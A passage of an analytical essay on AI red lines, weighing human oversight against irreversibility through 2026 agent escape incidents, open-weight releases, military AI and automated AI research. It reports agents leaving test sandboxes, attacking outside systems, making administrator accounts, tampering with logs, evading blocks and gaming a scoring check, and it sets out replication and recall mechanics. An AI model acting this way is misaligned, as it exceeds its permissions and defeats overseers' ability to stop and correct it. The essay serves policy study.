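| Anthropic, from April | Anthropic did not know that its models had internet access | At least twelve weeks for the earliest incidents | One model stopped by itself; a website removed the malicious package; the other runs finished | Data that a model had read, and the running of its code on 15 systems |
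| Medicare, 19 June | OpenAI and the Australian government did not know about the intrusion | Up to eight weeks for OpenAI, twelve for the government | Apparently the agent finished its task | Internal files that the agent had read |

### Breach or warning

Some of these episodes were arguably not contained. AISI is the only organisation that stopped its own agents while they were still misbehaving in the outside world. Hugging Face had to stop OpenAI's agents itself, and nobody stopped the agent in the Medicare portal. In all four episodes, the people running the agents did not intervene before something irreversible happened.

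On the oversight ground, every case was a breach, because the accountable people did not know what their agents were doing. AISI came closest to keeping oversight because it responded in an hour, but its agents had by then been active for three days. It was still a breach even though the agents were allowed to use the internet, because that permission covered downloading tools, not deceiving strangers.

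The Anthropic incidents are the hardest test of this verdict. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model pursue what people want. Its models attacked what they found because Anthropic had told them that everything was a simulation. Similarly, a demolition crew sent to the wrong address may follow its instructions perfectly and still destroy the house of someone who never agreed to it, but the owner's complaint is mainly against the office that wrote down the address. On the oversight ground, the runs were breaches by Anthropic, and they would have been even if the models had behaved as well as anyone could expect. But they seem less serious than the Medicare episode, in which the agent got around a portal that had blocked its requests.

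The irreversibility ground supports a milder verdict, that the episodes were at most warnings. Each had an effect that nobody can undo, because an agent or a stranger cannot unread a file. But Sunstein distinguishes irreversible harm from serious harm. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effect of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", and neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government seems to have lost a choice that it would have greatly valued later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly calls the Hugging Face episode a "warning shot".

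A contained escape can be a useful warning. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it searched its own. If the aim of a ban is to avoid irreversible outcomes, an escape that does little harm and from which people learn a lot may even be worthwhile, like the small trials in Gans' model of AI adoption. Someone who wants to preserve human oversight can value what was learned and still object to the escape, just as a hospital can learn from operating on the wrong patient and still regret the operation.

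But warnings help only if people act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The tests that led to the breach restarted two days after staff found agents with administrator-level control of an internal service.

Luck also contributed to the good outcomes. The Medicare portal held statistics, but an agent that got around the restrictions on a database of patient records could have permanently destroyed those patients' privacy. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were only trying to pass a test. Greenblatt says they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI adds that its scoring system did not make the check they were trying to defeat, so the break-in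 gained them nothing. El Cronista reports that at a conference in September, the heads of The Future Society and FAR.AI attributed the lack of a catastrophe to chance or to the models' narrow goals.

Four mild episodes are very little evidence that escapes are safe. If half of all escapes ended in disaster, four in a row would still avoid it one time in sixteen. The sample is also biased, because it excludes any escape that nobody has noticed.

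All four involved tests, training or internal research with reduced safeguards, so they are weaker evidence about the products the public uses. But according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken other unintended actions, several of them in regular use. In one case a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company said the effects were minimal.

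### Banning what comes before

A supporter of the irreversibility ground might say that a ban must also cover precursors, the acts that could lead to a permanent loss of control. If it covered only escapes that turned out to be permanent, nobody could enforce it until it was too late to regain control. Shooting ranges forbid people to point a gun at anyone, loaded or not, for the same reason.

Repetition makes this argument stronger. Suppose that each escape has a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent. One escape may seem tolerable, but after 69, at least one has more likely than not become permanent. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it takes about 700 escapes. As agents become more common, a rule that judged each escape separately could approve every one and still lead to disaster.

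Almost any fault might be a precursor of something worse. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent was assigned a routine bug fix but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of how loss of control could emerge after a system is in use. If this incident crossed a red line, so would many software errors. An absolute prohibition suits events that everyone agrees must never happen, and it would lose its authority if companies broke it every week.

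A ban that broad would also discourage people from looking for problems. Anthropic found its six runs by reviewing more than 141,000, and a company that had never checked would have had nothing to disclose. AISI's exercise might have been unlawful, even though its purpose was to find out what the agents would do.

Eurasia Review's article argues that an honest debate must distinguish between an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention and a system that nobody can bring back under control. Using this distinction, a ban on precursors could leave out mistakes and focus on conduct that makes later intervention harder, such as gaining lasting access, hiding evidence, resisting shutdown or making copies.

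The Hugging Face episode clearly meets this narrower test. The agents created administrator accounts for themselves, and Greenblatt reports that they tried to tamper with logs. AISI's worst case also meets it, because the agent disguised what it had done and left behind accounts that later agents found and used. The Medicare agent does not meet it, because it circumvented a restriction but apparently kept no access and hid nothing. The AWS agent does not meet it either. Anthropic's runs are less clear. None of its models tried to copy itself or escape, but one used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems.

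The test should not depend on what the AI intended. The agents that made themselves administrators were trying to solve an exercise, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that they wanted to be free of OpenAI. But an administrator account is just as hard to remove whatever the reason for creating it. Eurasia Review likewise argues that excessive persistence deserves as much attention as open hostility.

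The objection about software faults does not defeat this narrower precursor argument. But the two grounds are still not equivalent, because the Medicare episode counts as a breach on the oversight ground and falls outside the ban on precursors. Justifying the narrower ban also requires a reason to think that an escape could become permanent, which for self-replicating systems depends on whether anyone could recall them.

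### What a self-replicating system would need

As far as the published accounts show, none of the agents in the four episodes copied its own model to an outside computer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers used a model that ran on OpenAI's computers and sent commands from there, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down its own machines.

According to Fortune, OpenAI agents had been posting messages to one another on a German wiki. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround to a backup page for the others to find. The posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, which the researchers who studied the episode took as a sign that employees had shut the agents down. The moderators could not keep up by deleting messages, but somebody who controlled the computers running the agents could stop them at once. If a system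 had copied itself elsewhere, everyone would be limited, as the moderators were, to removing what it produced.

AISI has separately tested the skills a model would need to escape. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, cover getting computing power and money, obtaining a model's weights (its trained parameters), installing them on another machine and staying there. The best models at the time could do many of the tasks, such as renting a server, but struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would last. By the end of that year, two leading models had success rates above 60 percent on AISI's replication tests, but AISI still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed.

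The 2026 episodes provide some more recent evidence about the same skills. OpenAI's agents found working credentials, took control of servers and used another organisation's cloud application as a base, so they could obtain access to computers. Mythos 5 had more trouble obtaining money. To publish its package, it needed an email address, which required a phone number, which in turn required money. It tried several ways to get the money and failed at all of them, then found an email provider that did not ask for a number. Identity and payment checks therefore still obstructed one of the year's most capable models, but it needed only one lenient provider to get around them.

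No agent has publicly shown that it can do all of this in sequence against competent defenders. The speakers at the September conference went further, saying that models had already shown they can self-replicate. That is fair if they meant copying under test conditions, but the four episodes do not show a model surviving on its own.

### Finding every copy

To recall a self-replicating system, people would have to find its copies, cut off their computing power and revoke the access they have gained. Each step is hard to do completely, even for a company dealing with its own models. OpenAI had reported that the whole family of models behind the Hugging Face intrusion was shut down by 23 July, but it later found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. That version was on OpenAI's own computers, which the company was free to search, and OpenAI had no reason to expect that anyone was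 hiding it.

Outsiders would find it harder to detect an escaped system. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about detecting uncontrolled AI from publicly available evidence, such as internet address records. They rate the feasibility of spotting replication across infrastructure as low, but high if regulators give investigators access to private data. Copies in a commercial data centre leave traces with the company that runs it, but a system on somebody's own hardware leaves far fewer. The study found no confirmed case, so the ratings are expert judgements that nobody has checked against a real one.

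A simple calculation shows how thorough a search would have to be. Suppose that the number of copies multiplies by *g* between one search and the next, and that each search removes a share *s* of them. The population shrinks only if

*g × (1 − s) < 1.*

For their number to fall, each search must remove more than half of the copies if they double between searches, or more than 90 percent if they increase tenfold. Starting from 10,000 copies that double each week, weekly searches that remove 90 percent would be expected to leave fewer than one after six weeks. Searches that remove 60 percent would take 42 weeks, and if searches remove only 45 percent, the number of copies would keep growing.

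This calculation assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. In practice, searchers would remove the exposed copies first, leaving those in places nobody could search. A single remaining copy could start the process again.

### Cutting off power and access

The best reason to think that recall might work is that AI agents need computing power. The most capable models run on expensive specialised chips, mostly in large data centres. Bollinger and colleagues argue that an agent with frontier abilities has to send its reasoning through a few cloud providers, and that watching this traffic is the most reliable current detection method. Those providers could also refuse service.

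This works best against an agent that relies on a provider's model. It works less well against a system that has its own weights and a sympathetic or careless host, and worse still if efficient models come to run on ordinary equipment. Cutting the power also stops only a running copy. The weights are a file that can sit on a disk for years until a person or another AI system runs it again.

Governments would have few good options if providers could not contain an escape. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of last-resort measures against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide. It considered disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet and using specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. The study was pessimistic about all three. Some of these measures would do enormous and partly permanent damage, so a government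 might reasonably prefer to live with the escaped system, in which case the escape would count as irreversible.

Revoking access can also be difficult, as OpenAI found in its own network. In July, agents left decryption material and code in a shared storage area. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found them and used them to regain administrator access. These agents didn't need to keep a hidden foothold because they could create new credentials at any time. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. A recall that deleted every copy of one system could therefore still leave behind material that another system could use to regain access.

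Wiping the message board also did not remove whatever the models had learned from it. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the board in July had trained while the earlier one existed.

### The Conficker worm

Computer worms are the nearest precedent for AI that spreads by itself. Conficker, which appeared in late 2008, exploited a Windows flaw on computers whose owners had not installed Microsoft's fix. It infected millions of computers within months. Security companies, researchers and internet authorities formed an alliance that took over or blocked the internet addresses where the worm was due to collect instructions. This largely kept its makers from using it, but hundreds of thousands of machines were still infected years later.

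Copies of a leading AI model would be fewer and more conspicuous than copies of Conficker, which is one encouraging difference. Conficker was a tiny program that could run unnoticed on almost any unprotected Windows computer, whereas a leading AI model is an enormous file that needs costly hardware and enough electricity to noticeably raise its host's bills.

In other respects an AI system would be harder to deal with. The alliance succeeded by separating the worm from the people who directed it, but a capable AI agent can direct itself. Conficker changed only when its makers released a new version, while OpenAI's agents devised a new kind of message board within days of losing the old one. The world could tolerate the leftover Conficker infections because they did very little without instructions, but leftover copies of a capable agent might do a great deal.

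If data centre operators cooperated, a recall of today's largest models would therefore have a reasonable chance of stopping most running copies quickly. It would be much less likely to remove every stored copy, and nobody could prove that it had. This is enough to make the precursor argument serious for self-replication in particular. Unlike the owner of a chatbot that gives bad advice, the owner of a self-replicating system might never know whether withdrawing it had worked.

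### Deciding before the outcome is known

People usually learn whether an event was reversible by trying to reverse it, but a ban has to specify in advance what developers may not do. OpenAI's responders had to predict whether they could reverse an event on 27 June, when they saw agents using an improvised message board and decided to leave the tests running. Given what they knew, they may have thought they could stop the activity at any time. By the time the company understood what was happening, its agents had copied another company's private code.

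Even a judgement made afterwards that an escape was contained may prove wrong. On 7 July the problem appeared to be over, because OpenAI had removed the agents' credentials and fixed the known flaws, but it returned the next day. If a system could hide copies of itself, people could never be sure that they had recalled them all, only that they had found no more so far.

Eurasia Review's article proposes a category for such cases. When evidence about an intervention is missing or unreliable, it classes control as unverified rather than intact or lost. The organisation should then reduce the system's permissions until it can show that its control works, rather than wait for proof of danger. This is a sensible rule for operators, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who hold the records. A ban needs a more definite criterion, because if it covered every system whose control was unverified,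 what it prohibited would depend on how hard each company had tried to verify control.

One solution is to classify acts by features that people can check beforehand. The most useful feature is probably whether a copy would run on a computer that accountable people can identify and switch off. The step is likely to be reversible if it would, but otherwise nobody can promise to reverse it, however harmless the system seems. A similar test would apply to publishing a model's weights.

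Supporters of the irreversibility ground who adopted this test would be using the oversight ground's criterion. They cannot observe in advance whether a system's effects will be permanent, so they would ask who can find the system and stop it. They would still allow unapproved copying on machines that the developer could reliably wipe, as long as the copies could do no lasting harm in the meantime. Supporters of the oversight ground would forbid even that copying, because nobody had authorised it.

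## Irreversible harm that humans approved

The two grounds also lead to different conclusions in the opposite case from a contained escape, where the right people understand a step, approve it and stay in charge throughout, but nobody can undo the result. For example, a company publishes a powerful model, a commander fires a missile, or an obedient AI system helps its user kill a great many people. All three are objectionable on the irreversibility ground but, at first sight, not on the oversight ground.

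### Publishing a model for good

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional". They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own leading models. They advise developers to suspend a release if the model crosses a red line. If developers discover this only after the release, they can offer only measures to help the rest of society cope.

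The company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, publishing the weights permanently removes these options. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains, but Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. AISI's testers didn't need such examples to get past the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals of some hacking tasks, because asking again was enough. Removing dangerous material from the training data is a stronger defence, since nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned, though a user can still supply the missing information.

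Publishing a model differs from letting one escape because each copy runs on the computer of someone who can switch it off. But once the model is published, nobody can switch off every copy. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk more than closed release does. They may be underrating the danger, since the best hope of recalling an escaped system is that a few providers can refuse to run it.

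The case for open models is strong. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. Users of open models can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and researchers can study leading models they could never afford to train. Openness also helps people oversee AI, which gives supporters of the oversight ground reasons to welcome it. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and some research on how models work inside requires the weights.

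For many users, part of the benefit of an open model is that its release is permanent. AISI notes that no provider can change or retire an open model that people already depend on. A clinic that builds its records system around a hosted model has to trust the company to keep offering it, which is a mild case of the dependence that republicans dislike. If the developer could revoke an open release, the clinic would depend on the developer in the same way.

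Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, one of Z.AI's models, to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, although that is also a reason to give them better tools.

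In the worked example, a withdrawal that always works added 30 to the value of permission. A developer who publishes the weights loses that 30, so publishing is the better choice only if openness brings more than 30 in extra benefits. By waiting to publish, a developer can often get most of the advantages of both openness and the ability to withdraw. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

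Staging a release helps only with dangers that somebody finds or takes seriously in time. In October 2026, researchers at the institute Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Firefox's developers can deliver fixes faster in response, but nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3.

### How far open models trail closed ones

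Being able to withdraw a model doesn't help if an equally dangerous one is already public. Tse and colleagues advise developers to assess marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. The irreversibility ground is therefore strongest against the first public release of a model with a dangerous ability. Closed models usually reach such abilities first, which gives people some time to learn from them. AISI calls this interval preparation time for defenders.

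Several organisations have estimated how long it lasts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the institute's findings, and Mozilla based its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Estimate | Published | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking ability | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
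| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average, compared with about 3 in October 2025 |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |

The estimates differ on whether the gap is closing, and they may be too low. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even so, the gap is probably less than a year.

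That is not much time to learn whether a technology is safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, six months without a disaster would lower the probability that one was coming from 20 percent to only 19.6 percent. People can learn faster from deliberate testing than from waiting for accidents, and AISI does such testing on closed models. But its results protect the public only if the developers of open models act on them, and they aren't required to.

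TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open in October but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, partly for security. A competitor with a model similar to Muse Wonder might still release its weights, and one such release would be enough to make that level of capability openly available.

None of this supports a general ban on publishing weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA: "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". The model that diagnoses cassava disease is as hard to recall as one that writes malicious software, but there is no need to recall it. A red line would have to cover only models with specified dangerous abilities. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold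 for open models than for closed ones, because the developer must account for anything a skilled stranger could make the model do.

### Human decisions to use force

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point.

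Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The public knows about it mainly from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement after the talks. Rediff (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as reporting a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

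The later understanding covers more weapons but may require less human control. A commander who approves every target a machine suggests is "involved" but has little control over the decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained how they would monitor compliance. They have also not decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

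Both understandings ensure that a human makes the decision, but not that people can recover from the outcome. A president who ordered a nuclear strike after a week of careful thought would comply fully with the 2024 statement, though the strike would harm its victims as much as one launched by a machine. The statement is still valuable because, under it, a software fault could not start a war by itself and a person would have the chance to refuse.

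The irreversibility ground also has difficulties here, because all killing is irreversible. A ban on every serious and irreversible harm would forbid even defensive war, and hardly any government would sign it. Supporters of this ground could limit the ban to harms from which a whole society could not recover. That would cover a nuclear war but leave out many smaller disasters.

### Iran Air Flight 655

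One such disaster took place on 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iran Air Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, and the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. They had some reason to be afraid. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Iran had moved three F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and American analysts thought Iran might have armed them to attack ships.

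The captain, not a machine, decided to fire. He had the help of Aegis, a combat system that identifies and tracks dozens of targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that investigators found Aegis had been "working exceptionally well". The crew estimated the aircraft's speed at 450 knots. But the ship's computer records showed that it was flying far more slowly and was climbing, according to an ABC News account in the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*.

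The captain therefore acted on worse information than the ship had. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the crew were under severe stress and that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the investigation faulted one officer for not checking the information he passed on. A system that acted only on the recorded speed and altitude might not have fired, but one case does not justify giving such decisions to machines.

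Human command did not lead to much accountability either. Crowe and Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, said the mistakes were not due to negligence and that Iran bore heavy responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would face discipline. The Navy planned to modify the displays that showed approaching targets and to give Aegis operators psychological tests. Defenders of oversight hope for this kind of correction, which might prevent another such mistake but could not undo the passengers' deaths.

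### An AI system that obeys

In the third case, a user asks an AI system to help design a pathogen, and the pathogen then kills millions of people. The system follows the user's instructions, explains each step and would stop at once if asked. It doesn't copy itself, deceive the user or seek power, so it breaks none of the proposed rules on loss of control.

Nobody has publicly shown that a current system could give this much help, but some test scores are worrying. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its open model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Answering questions is much easier than building a weapon, so the result is weak evidence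 about real attacks, but it does suggest that a malicious user could get comparable advice without a closed model.

Whether people kept oversight in this case depends on who counts as an overseer. Oversight belongs to *accountable* people, and a terrorist working in secret answers to nobody, so a defender of the oversight ground can say that the terrorist's control of the system was never oversight. This reading is reasonable and explains why the company that runs a hosted model should watch for such requests. It helps less against a government whose officials are legally accountable for their orders and order the harm anyway.

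### Guarding the procedure or preventing the harm

Supporters of the irreversibility ground can raise the serious objection that a ban on loss of control protects a procedure but doesn't prevent the harm if it permits all these cases. Such a ban would punish a developer whose agent copied itself for an hour and did no damage, but not one who knowingly published a model that helped kill thousands.

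The usual reply is that these cases are misuse, which needs its own red lines. The Beijing scientists proposed separate lines on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Similarly, a law against drunk driving doesn't need to cover a sober driver who runs someone over on purpose, as long as another law covers murder. This is a good answer for the obedient AI, because a treaty could forbid building or supplying systems that help make biological weapons, whoever gives the order.

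The reply is less convincing for Iran Air 655, because the crew did not mean to attack civilians. It is weakest for open-weight release. A developer that publishes a model's weights has not misused them, and afterwards it cannot see who does or stop those people. The law can act reliably only before the release, so a red line against misuse would need a rule about what developers may publish. That rule would rest on the irreversibility ground, because its purpose is to prevent releases that nobody can take back.

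### Whose approval counts

Defenders of oversight can also deny that the right people approved. Nobody asked the passengers in the Airbus case, for example. A company that publishes a model exposes people all over the world to its misuse, and its directors cannot consent on their behalf. Under the republican argument, a body accountable to the public would make such a decision.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, recommends something similar for software that helps officials decide whom to jail or which families to investigate. An agency would have to justify the software in writing, with evidence that any human oversight of it works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the software, so a refusal could still prevent the harm.

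A strict requirement for everyone's approval, however, would forbid almost everything. Even a chemistry textbook affects people who never agreed to its publication. Which decisions need wide approval depends on how grave their effects could be and whether anyone could reverse them, so the oversight ground has to rely on the same test as the irreversibility ground.

Public approval can also be mistaken. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. Americans can vote out the politicians who made that choice, but people elsewhere cannot, and voting them out would not recall the models released in the meantime. If everyone alive understood a permanent risk and accepted it, only the irreversibility ground would still justify a ban. Its supporters could argue that the ban protects people not yet born, or that a later public might know better.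 But the ban would overrule the considered judgement of everyone alive, and they should find that uncomfortable.

### Whether failed oversight was real oversight

The most appealing reply is that failed oversight was never real oversight. Knowing what is going on is part of oversight, and the passengers would have lived if the crew of the *Vincennes* had known they were shooting at an airliner.

This reply is partly right, but it can easily become circular. If every disaster counts as proof that the oversight was not real, then real oversight prevents disasters by definition, and nobody can tell whether they have it until the danger has passed.

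Laws that require oversight do little to break the circle. Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a clerk who approves everything. Fourteen emphasised human discretion. The other seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely. He notes that the phrase "meaningful human control", which the termination principle uses, has the same problem in debates about autonomous weapons.

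Green found three things that these seven documents treat as signs of meaningful oversight, and he compared each with the research:

- *Authority to overrule the algorithm.* People often have this authority and use it badly. American judges regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more of them.
- *Understanding of how the algorithm works.* Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong.
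- *Independent judgement.* People tend to defer to automated advice, and training does not cure them of it. In London, police judged the matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Child welfare staff in one American county overruled many of their algorithm's errors. People also do better when they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. But Green doubts that training and design can remove the problem, since agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it does the task better than people, and then ask the same people to catch its mistakes.

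He finds another kind of circularity in a Wisconsin case about a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. But there is no reason to use a score that may never change a decision. Military commanders face the same difficulty because they want AI for its speed. An officer who checks everything independently gives up that speed, while one who does not provides little oversight. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

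Green's evidence mostly concerns algorithms that make predictions about people, and it predates today's AI agents. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its tests continue despite an alert fits the pattern, but one episode cannot show how often this happens.

Defenders of oversight can avoid circular reasoning by setting a standard in advance. An inspector could ask reviewers to assess, under realistic time pressure, a hundred recommendations she knows are wrong, and count how many they catch. Oversight is real if they catch enough of them, whatever happens afterwards. The crew of the *Vincennes* might well have failed such a test during an exercise, since the Navy later saw reason to change both the displays and the selection of operators. If so, defenders could fairly call the crew's oversight inadequate without mentioning the outcome.

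But reviewers can meet a testable standard of oversight and still miss a fatal error. Suppose that reviewers catch 95 percent of errors, which meets the agreed standard, and that a system makes 1,000 life-or-death recommendations, of which 2 percent are wrong. Of those 20 errors, one on average gets past the reviewers, and somebody dies. Defenders of the oversight ground have to accept that genuine oversight sometimes ends in irreversible harm. Oversight alone is not enough where even one failure would be intolerable.

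The reply also applies only to factual mistakes. A president who orders a nuclear strike may know exactly what will follow. Z.AI tested GLM-5.3, released it in stages and then deliberately published the weights. If publishing them turns out to have been the wrong choice, closer supervision of the model would not have prevented it.

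## Self-improvement approved one step at a time

A company publishes a model's weights on a particular day, and someone can still stop the release until then. Self-improvement may happen gradually, without any such deadline, as each new model writes a little more of its successor's code and plans a few more of the experiments than the last one did, with a person in charge approving every stage.

The proposed bans forbid only self-improvement without human approval, so they allow self-improvement that is approved one step at a time. Neither the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* nor the Beijing statement specifies how much a single approval may cover. A manager could authorise self-improvement by signing off on every training run, or by approving in January whatever experiments the model selects that year.

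### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed someone to step in.

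AI can do more of the research without speeding it up much. In August, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, the company still found no sustained doubling.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a higher figure after an 11-week investigation inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

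The newer figure is probably better, because METR saw scores for unreleased models, but it is far from exact. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The figure also applies only to well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress has only doubled, so either something else is holding research back or, more likely, people overestimate how much AI helps them.

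METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. Nothing METR describes would breach the proposed ban on unauthorised self-improvement.

Whether the acceleration will feed on itself depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of this feedback in one of METR's *Notes*. As a simpler example, suppose a company takes six months to build a model that makes its research 1.5 times as fast. If the next improvement needs twice as much research because the company has used up its easy ideas, the next model takes eight months, so progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work. If the next improvement needs only 1.2 times as much research, the next model takes 4.8 months, and if the pattern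 continues, the one after that takes 3.8.

METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and no bottleneck that would stop progress within a year. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

### When approval stops being informed

The oversight ground permits all of this as long as people can understand each step and refuse it. Both become harder as AI does more of the work.

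Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. If people spend the same number of hours on review as before, they can give each line only an eighth of the attention. They can ask an AI system to check and summarise the code, but then most of what they know about a step comes from the kind of system that proposed it. Even an honest summary may leave out a detail that would have changed the reviewer's mind.

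Bollinger and colleagues report that as agents prove useful, their operators review the results less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. The operators gradually hand over decisions they never intended to give up.

Outsiders may also have too little time to assess each model. In the example where each model takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, the company would finish its fifth model before outsiders could complete an 11-week assessment of the fourth.

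A reviewer who fully understands a step may still be unable to refuse it because of competition. If AI doubles the pace of research, a company that stops using it will move at half the speed of rivals that keep using it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If no company can withhold approval without falling too far behind, requiring approval does little more than keep people informed.

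The public sees less of the evidence than the reviewers do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason, but on the republican argument the public should control a power it will have to live under, and people cannot give informed approval to research when the details are too dangerous to show them.

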